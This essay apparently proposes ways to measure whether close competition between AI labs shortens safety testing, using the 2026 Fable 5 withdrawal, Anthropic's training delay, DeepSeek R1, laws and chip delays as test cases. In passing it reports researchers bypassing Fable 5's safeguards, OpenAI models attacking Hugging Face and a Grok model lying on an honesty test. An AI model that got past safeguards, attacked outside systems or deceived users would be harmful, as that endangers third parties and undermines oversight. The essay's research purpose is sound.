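Customers of AI companies quickly notice wrong answers, outages and leaks of their own data. They rarely find out whether a lab spent two weeks or two months checking that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon. If the check misses a danger, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product. For such tests v is close to zero, so the formula predicts that closer competition will shorten them. Regulators face a similar imbalance, since a missed FDA deadline is obvious but the harm from a poor review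 may take years to emerge.

This leads to a more specific prediction, that when a rival catches up, a lab will cut its tests for rare and catastrophic dangers more than its reliability tests, which it may even expand. If it does expand them, a study that counted only total testing days could miss both changes because they would partly cancel out. If tests got shorter because of automation or smaller updates, there would be no obvious reason for the cuts to fall mainly on the tests that customers can't see, unless those were also the easiest to automate or to carry over from the previous model.

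## Tests that use outside shocks to rivals and rules

A study of AI labs needs an outside change like the deadlines that Congress set for the FDA. For example, a rival might suddenly gain or lose ground for reasons unrelated to how carefully a lab tests its own models. If the lab then changes its testing, its own caution can't have caused the change in the gap between the two companies.

### Three ways to use an outside change

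An event study compares behaviour just before and just after a dated event. Suppose a lab spends an average of 500 hours a week on safety tests in the six weeks before a rival's surprise release and 440 in the three weeks after it. The 60-hour drop measures the effect of the release only if testing would otherwise have stayed level. If testing was already falling by 10 hours a week, it would have averaged 455 in the later weeks anyway, so the release accounts for only 15 of the 60 hours.

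Difference-in-differences takes the change at the lab being studied and subtracts the change at a lab that the event did not affect. If testing at the second lab fell from 300 hours to 270 over the same weeks, the release reduced testing at the first lab by 60 − 30 = 30 hours. This assumes that testing at both labs would have changed by the same amount without the release, and the result can depend on whether that change is measured in hours or percentages. The first lab cut its testing by 12% and the second by 10%, a difference of only two percentage points. The method also assumes that the second lab didn't react to the release. If 10 of its 30 lost hours were a response, the true effect on the first lab is 40 hours.

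An instrument has to affect caution only through closeness. Researchers estimate the race effect by dividing the change in caution that accompanies the instrument by the change in the lead. In the two equations from the race models, C = bG + u and G = dC + v, suppose the race effect b is 0.4 and d is −0.5, so each month of testing shortens the leader's lead by half a month. If a fire at a supplier sets the rival back three months, the leader adds a month of testing, and its lead grows by 2.5 months instead of three. Dividing 1 by 2.5 gives 0.4, the true race effect, whereas the ordinary regression gave −0.08.

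For an instrument Z, the general formula is

cov(Z, C)/cov(Z, G) = b + cov(Z, u)/cov(Z, G).

The last term is zero only if Z is unrelated to everything else that affects caution. With real events, this assumption is usually the most likely to fail.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access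 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the other dates. The company had released both models on 9 June, so Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order weakened a close competitor for a reason unrelated to testing at OpenAI or Google. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the order was close to an accident rather than a punishment for unusually weak safeguards.

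The order's effect on closeness is less clear, because it differs by index. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model had been 0.8 points behind Fable 5. Without Fable 5, OpenAI was ahead of everything Anthropic still sold, probably by somewhat less than its 5.8-point lead in April. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid remote-work projects, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. That was about double the score of the next-best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. OpenAI was therefore still behind on that index, but by much less than before.

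If OpenAI's managers went by the first index, the race claim implies that they became more careful during those 19 days. Release dates can hardly show this, because OpenAI introduced six version names in the first 11 months of 2026, or about one every eight weeks, and a 19-day window would contain a third of a release on average. Researchers would instead need records of decisions, such as OpenAI's and Google's planned launch dates and test plans on 11 June and 30 June, the tests they waived in between, and the hours they gave outside evaluators.

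The window contained one important launch, but the government influenced that too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The staged access is therefore poor evidence of how careful OpenAI itself wanted to be. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month before the release, so the talks began before the order against Anthropic.

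The order also gave rivals a reason of their own to be careful. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. Any lab that agreed would have checked its safeguards again, whatever the size of its lead. In the formula for the instrument, this is the term cov(Z, u). Some detailed records could help separate the two reasons:

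| What to compare at OpenAI and Google | If less pressure from Anthropic made them careful | If fear of the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch dates | Later | Later |
| Tests of safeguards against hacking | More | Many more |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | More | Little change |
| After Fable 5 returned | The extra care fades | The extra care lasts |

Even the last row is hard to use, because conditions in July were not the same as in early June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Other labs could expect similar demands.

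Managers react to how long they expect a rival to be gone, and Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding on the first day. A lab that expected Fable 5 back within weeks had little reason to lengthen a test, and might even have hurried because Anthropic's customers were looking for a substitute. A finding that OpenAI's testing didn't change in June would therefore be very weak evidence about the effect of a lasting change in the gap between labs.

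### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Testing whether a lab's caution affects how close the competition is, rather than the reverse, requires a lab that becomes more careful for reasons unrelated to its competitive position. Anthropic may be such a lab. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of its next model's training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

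Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the use of one model inside the company, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These two measures and the pretraining delay should affect the gap at different times. Pausing releases can change the public gap within days, while limiting internal use slows research over the following weeks. The pretraining delay can't affect any ranking until the new model would otherwise have been ready, so it wouldn't explain Anthropic falling behind in December.

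Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model puts the median setback to the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The setback is small because Anthropic is continuing its research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the delayed model will use.

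If the setback to Anthropic's position is about the same size, each day of this kind of caution costs it 0.05 to 0.07 days of lead. That is far below the half day per day in the earlier numerical examples. With d = −0.06, a true race effect of 0.4 and equal variances, the ordinary regression would return

(0.4 − 0.06)/(1 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.34.

Reverse causality would then hardly matter. But the estimate comes from a simulation and is about pretraining. Each day a lab holds back a finished model sets its public position back by a day.

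Anthropic had also kept the Mythos models from general release earlier in the year, between February and June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was defending his company against a critic and had strong reason to stress the loss, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's lead on the public index that April.

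A third kind of caution, at the other extreme, delays a lab's own research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. A lab that keeps doing this loses some time with each new model, and the delays compound because each model helps build the next.

| Kind of caution | Modelled setback | Milestone |
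|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| A 14-day wait for every model | About 4 weeks | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |

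In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model's assumptions, so their agreement doesn't show that they're right.

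Even a large effect would be hard to see in Epoch AI's index, where the 90% interval for Fable 5 was 6.5 points wide. Six weeks of progress adds 1.6 points at 14 points a year, or 3.3 at the 29 points a year that dprkay takes from METR's trend line for Anthropic. Three days of progress adds about 0.2 points at the faster rate. If the index shows no change next spring, both Amodei and the AI Futures Project could still be right.

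The event also has to be a shock to caution, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was:

- **The lead may have caused the delay.** Anthropic's own policy promises delay when it has a significant lead, and by early December its best internal model was about seven points ahead of its best public one. If managers felt safely in front, they may have been careful because of the gap.
- **The delay may have changed little.** A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.
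- **Other things changed at the same time.** Amodei said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Those moves could slow the company for much longer than six weeks.

Rivals had warning as well. Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had by then paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. If both labs slow down by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and researchers who study only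 the gap would wrongly conclude that caution does not slow a lab's progress. They should compare each lab with its own earlier trend as well as with the other lab.

Chinese labs aren't a clean comparison group either. Some of them distil American models, which means they train their own models on the American models' outputs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower progress in the US would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy. Anthropic's delay could therefore slow the labs that researchers use to show what would have happened without it.

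Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but that alone doesn't show that investors reward caution. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, its shares move with other technology stocks, and rumours about its work on encryption had circulated all weekend. A proper event study of the share price would at least subtract the market's movement that morning.

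The delay counts against the strongest version of the race claim, that no lab can risk holding back when a rival is level with it. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November, and Anthropic still held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes this to a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract recruits and customers and others then copy them. But if the training delay set Anthropic back only three days, it is weak evidence that a lab will accept a real loss of position, and the paused releases are the better test.

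### DeepSeek R1 and the problem of anticipation

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Five weeks before R1's release, o1 had put OpenAI about six months ahead on Epoch AI's index. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases".

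In his remark, Altman linked a change in release dates to a particular rival. None of the testimony about GPT-4o or o3 makes such a link. But he didn't say which releases he meant, or whether OpenAI would bring them forward by testing less. It might instead have cut product work or released models that were already waiting for launch.

Researchers running an event study could easily mistake o3-mini for a hurried response to R1, because OpenAI launched it on 31 January, 11 days after R1. The launch was in fact on schedule, since Altman had said on 17 January that OpenAI had finalised a version and planned to ship it in about two weeks. Any model whose launch date OpenAI had fixed before 20 January therefore belongs in the "before" group, even if customers got it later.

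R1 wasn't a complete surprise either. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024 and released V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December. Suppose that R1 would eventually lead a lab to cut its tests by 10 days, and that by mid-January its managers thought such a model 60% likely. If they reacted in proportion, they had already cut 6 days, and only 4 remained to cut after the release. In general, the change at the event is

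(1 − p) × the full effect,

where p is the probability that managers gave the event beforehand.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing behaviour after R1 with behaviour before the November preview. This captures all 10 days, but also the effects of everything else that happened over the winter, including the full release of o1. Alternatively, they can divide the 4 days by 1 − p, which again gives 10, but they need to know p. Dated internal forecasts would be the best source for p. The fall in Nvidia's shares is weaker evidence because it shows only that investors were surprised, and they may have followed DeepSeek less closely than OpenAI's researchers did.

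Researchers should also look for changes before R1's release. If a lab's tests started getting shorter in December, managers may have expected R1, or something else may have been shortening the tests all along. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a graph, but they could from minutes of a meeting about DeepSeek.

R1 did more than make the competition closer. DeepSeek described how it had trained the model, which helped other labs build reasoning models quickly and gave them more to release. Because anyone could download R1, a lab might also have decided that restricting a model of similar ability would prevent less harm. Either change could have led a lab to shorten its tests even if it didn't care about its lead. And since every leading lab learned of R1 at once, none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison.

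DeepSeek's R1 makes the short tests of o3 in April 2025 look more consistent with the race claim, because o1's large lead had lost much of its value by the end of January. But Meta, Google and xAI, the rivals named in the Financial Times article, all released new models between R1 and o3, so an event study couldn't separate the effects of those releases from the effect of R1.

### Labs and models under different rules

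Researchers could also use the start dates of new laws as tests. For example, they could compare companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that didn't, before and after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025 and before and after enforcement began a year later.

The trouble is that companies chose whether to sign. A company that already tested its models for four weeks gave up little by signing, while one that wanted to test for a week had a reason to refuse. The invented figures below show average days of testing at two groups of companies:

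| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Non-signatories | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the Code's effect is three extra days of testing in late 2025. But signatories' tests had also lengthened by three days relative to other companies' tests in early 2025, before the duties began, so the Code may have had no effect. The early 2025 data make this mistake visible, but they wouldn't help if a company had hired a new head of safety in July 2025 who both signed the Code and lengthened the tests.

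The actual groups are also badly matched. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which haven't signed, have let people download many of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have signed, mostly sell access to theirs and compete for first place. A difference between the groups could therefore come from business model, home country or competitive pressure. The Act also binds companies that don't sign the Code, so the comparison would measure the effect of signing and miss most of the effect of the Act.

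A better test would group companies by something they couldn't adjust after seeing the rules, such as Europe's share of their 2023 revenue. Companies with more to lose in Europe should respond more strongly, whether or not they signed. This still assumes that European sales aren't linked to some other change in testing.

The EU and California set different thresholds for training compute, which allows another comparison. The EU presumes that a model is advanced enough to need the full safety duties if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, so when it took effect on 1 January 2026, it added duties only for models above the higher threshold. Suppose that tests of those models then went from 30 days to 34, and tests of models between the two thresholds went from 25 to 27. The estimated effect of SB 53 would be the four-day increase minus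 the two-day increase, or two days. The EU's rules are less likely to explain the difference because they already covered both groups.

A compute threshold doesn't depend on a lab's choice to sign, but the lab still chooses how much compute to use. If many models sit just below a threshold, some labs have probably kept them there deliberately, and those labs may also be the ones that least want to test. Outsiders often have to estimate the compute as well. An estimate of 8 × 10^25 that could be wrong by a factor of two covers everything from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, so it can't show which side of California's threshold the model is on.

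Labs may also apply one procedure to all their models. Anthropic could in principle supply models on both sides of the threshold in California's SB 53, since most of its 2026 models seem to fall below it. But if the law led Anthropic to improve its testing for every model, comparing the two groups would show no effect even though the law had worked. Larger models are also usually more capable, so testing for them might have increased without the law.

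With a good estimate of the law's effect, researchers could subtract it from the total change in testing time to see how much other causes contributed. If the law adds four days to the tests of large models, but those tests become six days shorter over the same period, other causes have shortened them by ten days. Those causes may include competition, automation and smaller updates.

New York's RAISE Act is the next legal change researchers could study, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the middle of Anthropic's training delay. That overlap makes it hard to separate the law's effect on Anthropic from the delay's. Researchers could still record the labs' test plans in December, before the law applies, but they would have to leave Anthropic out or treat it separately.

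### Late chips as an instrument

Labs depend on chips that other companies design and make, and these sometimes arrive late. In August 2024, after press reports that its new Blackwell chips would be delayed by at least three months, Nvidia said it had changed their production design because too few of them worked. The delay should have hurt labs waiting for those chips more than Google, which trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design. It could therefore have widened or narrowed the gaps between labs for a reason unrelated to how any of them tested its models.

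A delay that hits only Google's rivals is a better instrument for studying Google's caution than a delay in Google's own chip supply. A chip shortage can lengthen a lab's automated tests and hold up its launch, and both would look like caution.

Suppose that such delays add half a month to Google's lead on average, and that Google then tests for three days longer. The estimate is 3/0.5, or six extra days of testing per extra month of lead. But suppose one of those three days has another cause. Customers who can't get enough capacity from OpenAI turn to Google, its servers fill up, and its next model launches a day late, which gives testers an extra day. The true race effect is then 2/0.5, or four days per month.

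This error grows as the instrument gets weaker. If late chips move the lead by only a tenth of a month, one stray day adds ten days per month to the estimate. The instrument is likely to be weak, because a lab can rent chips elsewhere, train a smaller model or improve its methods while it waits. A late delivery may also take half a year or more to affect a release, and several rivals may have overtaken each other by then.

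Chip deliveries aren't random either. When chips are scarce, the labs in the greatest hurry may pay more to get them first, and those labs may also be the most willing to cut tests. Researchers should therefore ignore who eventually got the chips and instead multiply the orders each lab had placed before the flaw became known by the length of the supplier's delay. The contracts for those orders are mostly confidential, and the labs have also spread their orders over more suppliers. Anthropic, for instance, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, so a fault at one supplier now affects its position less than it would affect a lab with a single supplier.

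## Comparisons within one lab, and how much data a test needs

Late chips, export orders and new laws usually affect a whole company at once. But a large lab releases several kinds of model, and each kind has its own rivals. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models, which programmers use to write code, and Veo, which generates video. Such a lab could be level with a competitor in coding and several months ahead in video. If close competition makes labs less careful, we would expect the lab to cut testing of its coding model more than testing of its video model, even though the same executives decide on both.

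The figures below are invented. They show one lab's releases in two quarters of the same year.

| Release | Lead over nearest rival (months) | Capability step (points) | Safety testing (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, spring | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Coding model, autumn | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Video model, spring | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Video model, autumn | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The lab's lead in coding shrank by 4 months, and its tests of coding models got 12 days shorter. The video tests also got 4 days shorter, although the lead in video hadn't changed, so something else was shortening tests across the lab. Subtracting those 4 days from the 12 leaves 8. The coding step was also 2 points smaller in autumn. If other releases show that each point takes 2 days to test, the smaller step accounts for 4 of the 8 days. The remaining 4 days, divided by the 4 months of lost lead, give an effect of one day per month.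 A study of the coding models alone would divide all 12 days by 4 months and report an effect of three days per month.

With many releases, a regression can do the same subtraction:

T = L + Q + K + bG + cS + e

T is the number of days the lab tested a release. L is a constant for each lab, Q for each quarter, and K for each kind of model. G is the lab's lead, in months, for that kind of model. S is the size of the capability step, and e covers everything else. As before, b is the race effect.

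L accounts for a lab's lasting habits, such as a chief executive's taste for moving fast. Q accounts for anything that affected every lab equally in a given quarter, such as a law. K accounts for differences in the tests each kind of model needs. A video model, for example, needs fewer tests for hacking and more for faked footage of real people. A stricter version replaces L and Q with a separate constant for every lab in every quarter. This also accounts for a change at one lab, such as a new head of safety, but it can use only the quarters in which a lab released at least two kinds of model.

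Including S accounts for smaller releases, provided that researchers can measure the size of each step. Epoch AI's index doesn't rank video generators, so they would need their own scale and their own value of c. S may also be a mediator, so researchers should report b with and without it. In the example, b is one day per month with S and two without.

Better testing tools are harder to rule out as an explanation for shorter tests. A computer can check a lot of code by running it, while people may have to watch a video to judge it, so automation probably shortens coding tests more. If coding is also where rivals are closest, the regression's estimate of the effect of competition will include some of the time that automation saved. A good check would be to look at a quarter in which competition was closer in video than in coding.

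A law can cause a similar error if it covers a lab's large coding model but not its smaller video model. Reverse causality also remains a problem, because a lab that rushes its coding model improves its position against rivals in coding. The design therefore works best when combined with an outside shock to one of the two contests.

The two models may also share testers. Suppose video testing lost 4 days, 2 of them because the lab moved staff to finish the coding model. Only the other 2 days then reflect a change across the lab, and the effect is (12 − 2 − 4)/4, or 1.5 days per month instead of 1.

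xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 shows why K matters. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Competition in coding may have influenced that decision, or xAI may simply think honesty matters less in a coding tool. If xAI always treats coding models this way, K accounts for the difference. Only a change in that treatment as rivals get closer would be evidence of a race effect.

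### Outcomes that a rival should not affect

Researchers can look for hidden causes with a negative control, which here is an outcome that better testing processes would improve but a close rival should not affect. One candidate is the time a lab needs to rerun its old automated tests on an old model. Faster reruns win no customers, but new software and extra processors should speed them up about as much as they speed up the same tests on a new model.

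Suppose a rerun took 10 days in 2024 and takes 4 now, a fall of 60%, while automated testing of new models has gone from 25 days to 5. Better tools would have cut the 25 days to 10, so some other cause has to explain the further drop from 10 to 5.

Researchers can also replace T with the rerun time in the regression, and b should then be close to zero. If reruns get faster whenever the lead shrinks, something the researchers haven't measured, such as a large delivery of chips, is probably affecting both. The control fails if a lab buys faster tools because a rival is close. It also covers only automated work, not trials with volunteers or scaffolds that experts build by hand.

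Researchers can check for reverse causality by adding next quarter's lead to the regression alongside the current lead. Next quarter's lead can't have caused tests that are already over. If it still predicts this quarter's testing, either managers expected the rival to catch up or the shorter tests changed the lead.

### Developers with less reason to race

Some organisations build language models without selling them. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the OLMo models, and Swiss public institutions released one called Apertus in 2025. These organisations could serve as a comparison group, like the publicly funded consortia that Hill and Stein used to separate the effect of a protein's difficulty from the effect of scientists rushing.

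Suppose that such developers cut their tests from 20 days to 14 between 2024 and 2026, while commercial labs cut theirs from 60 to 24. If better tools shortened everyone's tests by 30%, they would have brought the commercial labs down to 42 days. Competition, smaller releases or law would have to explain the remaining 18-day reduction.

However, the 30% may not carry over. Public and nonprofit models are much weaker than the leading labs' models, so their developers have less reason to run the slow tests for dangerous abilities, which automation shortens least. These developers also have fewer processors to spread the automated tests over. Their models have generally been too small for the EU's full safety duties, so the comparison can't remove the effect of law. The developers also compete with one another for grants and reputation, and may hurry to meet a conference deadline.

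### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when testing will change and for which models. The table assumes that only one of them applies.

| Explanation | Timing | Models affected | Testing per capability point | Problems found after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Tests shorten after managers learn that a rival is close, and lengthen when the lead grows | Those with a close rival | Falls | More, especially rare dangers that customers don't notice |
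| Smaller releases | Tests shorten when releases become more frequent | Those the lab updates often | Stays about the same | No increase per point gained |
| Better processes | Tests shorten when new tools arrive, and stay short | Those whose tests software can run and grade | Falls in days but not in the number of checks | No increase |
| Law | Tests change around legal dates | Those the law covers | Moves towards the legal standard | Fewer if tests lengthen, although reporting duties can raise the count |
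| Reverse causality | Tests shorten first, and the lead changes afterwards | Those whose tests the lab cut, whatever its rivals were doing | Falls | More |

Race pressure and reverse causality predict the same results in the last two columns, so only dated records can distinguish them. Race pressure and better processes both reduce the days of testing per point. When the lead grows again, that number should rise if race pressure had reduced it, but not if better processes had, because a lab that has automated its tests has no reason to go back to the slow ones.

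Several causes probably act together, and a researcher who sees the data first can fit some mixture of them to almost any pattern. It would be better to write down the expected size of each effect in advance, much as Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions.

### How many releases a test needs

To compare testing time in two groups of releases, such as those with a close rival and those without, each group needs about

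n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

releases. Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For half a standard deviation, n is 63. It falls to 16 for a whole standard deviation and rises to about 250 for a quarter of one.

The public record is much smaller than that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects what is publicly known about how long outside evaluators had with models before release. It lists 13 entries, eight for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google, and several give no exact length. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

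Five of the entries are METR's studies of OpenAI models. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 21 with GPT-5 and 14 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These times have a standard deviation of about six days. If other releases vary as much, a study would need 126 of them to reliably detect a difference of three days, or half a standard deviation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together introduced only 42 version names between the start of 2023 and early December 2026.

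METR had three times as long to evaluate GPT-5 in August 2025 as it had for GPT-4.5 that February, although OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index was smaller in August than at o1's launch in December 2024. The race claim predicts the opposite. But these are only two studies by one evaluator, and METR may have wanted more time for GPT-5 because it expected a more capable model.

A regression would need fewer releases, 32 per group, if the lab, the quarter and the size of the step explained half of the variation in testing time. But small differences in the records matter when the effect is only a few days.

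The count also assumes that each release adds separate information about closeness. If a study uses one measure for the whole industry, such as the gap between the top two labs, every release in a quarter has the same value. The variance of a quarter's average testing time is

P + R/m,

where m is the number of releases in the quarter, R is the variance between releases, and P is the variance between quarters that has nothing to do with closeness. If P is 9 and R is 36, going from 4 releases to 100 lowers the variance only from 18 to 9.4. No number of releases can bring it below 9.

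The sample size is then the number of quarters, and there have been 16 since the start of 2023. With eight in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.4 standard deviations of the quarterly averages, and the formula is somewhat optimistic for samples this small. Reaching 63 quarters per group would take more than 31 years of data. Neighbouring quarters also resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than 16.

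Comparing coding with video helps because the two contests can differ in closeness during the same quarter. But all the coding models belong to one contest, so two contests over 16 quarters provide at most 32 separate values of closeness.

### Why five labs are too few

Some events affect a single lab, as Anthropic's training delay did in November 2026. Researchers can use a permutation test to measure how unusual that lab's change was. Suppose they follow five labs and the affected one has the largest decline. They then repeat the calculation, treating each of the other labs in turn as the affected one. The real assignment gives the largest of the five results, so the p-value is one in five, or 0.2.

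If an event affects only one lab, the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is one divided by the total number of labs, even if the affected lab lost ten times as much ground as any other. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 unaffected labs, and there aren't that many companies near the front. If an event hit two labs out of five, there would be ten possible pairs and the lowest p-value would be 0.1.

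Studying more events would help more than adding labs. Two independent events that each affect one of five labs have 25 possible combinations, so the p-value could fall to 0.04. A p-value of 0.2 doesn't show that the event had no effect. Meeting minutes showing that managers cut a test because of a rival would be strong evidence about that decision, even from a single lab.

Zhu's study of safety frameworks shows how much the choice of unit matters. It tested whether companies reveal more about their revisions when they list the changes than when they describe them in prose. The 392 material changes came from only eight revisions, five with lists and three with prose. Changes in the same revision tend to resemble each other, so Zhu permuted the labels of the eight revisions, which gives 56 possible assignments and a lowest possible p-value of about 0.018. The two groups differed by eight percentage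 points, which Zhu couldn't distinguish from chance.

### The missing records

Researchers would need four facts about every release that labs rarely publish together:

- the dates on which each test started and ended
- the exact version of the model that the testers had
- the tests that the lab waived, and its reasons
- the date on which employees could first use the model for ordinary work

Dates matter because one model can have several testing times. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week, but outside testers worked with versions of the model for about two and a half months before launch, by miclchen's estimate, and for about six weeks after it. Sources can also report different durations for the same test. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reports three weeks. These figures agree only if OpenAI was counting working days.

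Evaluators may not start testing a model on the day they receive it. Apollo Research got its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, but indicated that its real testing time was shorter. It declined to give a formal assessment because designing the experiments would have taken too long. Recording this in a spreadsheet as 12 days of outside testing would be misleading.

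The number of testing days also doesn't measure how much access the testers had. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, from sending prompts with little background information to examining the model's internals. They suggest that the lightest level may suit minor updates and that larger updates need more. A lab that followed this advice would give evaluators less access to a minor update without being any less careful, so researchers should record both the level of access and the size of the update.

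Google's Deep Think shows why the version matters. According to Gallagher, the mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test in February 2026, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the Deep Think update, and later said that it had done more tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think was already running on a new model. If so, a database that linked Deep Think to the Gemini 3 Pro tests would be wrong, and nobody outside Google could correct it.

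Waivers are hard to reconstruct because labs can disagree with outsiders about whether a requirement applied. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. A dated entry giving that reason before the release would show whether OpenAI already understood the rule this way.

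Some pressure would not show up in a list of waived tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. To check such judgements, researchers would need the raw test results as well as the conclusions.

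The date of internal use matters most for models that a lab holds back from customers. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding models back this way unless the lab delays internal use too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to place evaluators inside labs, so it has an interest in the argument, but the order of events supports the argument. The date of internal use is also easy enough to record. METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models, which Brinton reproduces, plots each one by the date when most employees could use it.

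### Who could supply them

Labs presumably have most of this information already and could print it in every system card. But a lab that chooses what to publish can leave out its shortest tests. Many models that outsiders worked on are missing from miclchen's list because no one disclosed how long the work took. If the missing tests are mostly short, the published average is too high, and it could rise over time simply because labs became more selective.

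A regulator could require every company to fill in the same form. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Asking each company for four more facts per release would fit that approach and include labs that never volunteer such details.

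Auditors may soon be able to help too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, if the auditors agreed on one format at the start, records from all six companies would be comparable from 2027.

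Gallagher objects that audits achieve little when companies set themselves easy standards, because the companies will pass. That is a serious problem for an audit meant to prevent harm, but it matters less here because an auditor can record when a test ended without judging whether the test was good enough.

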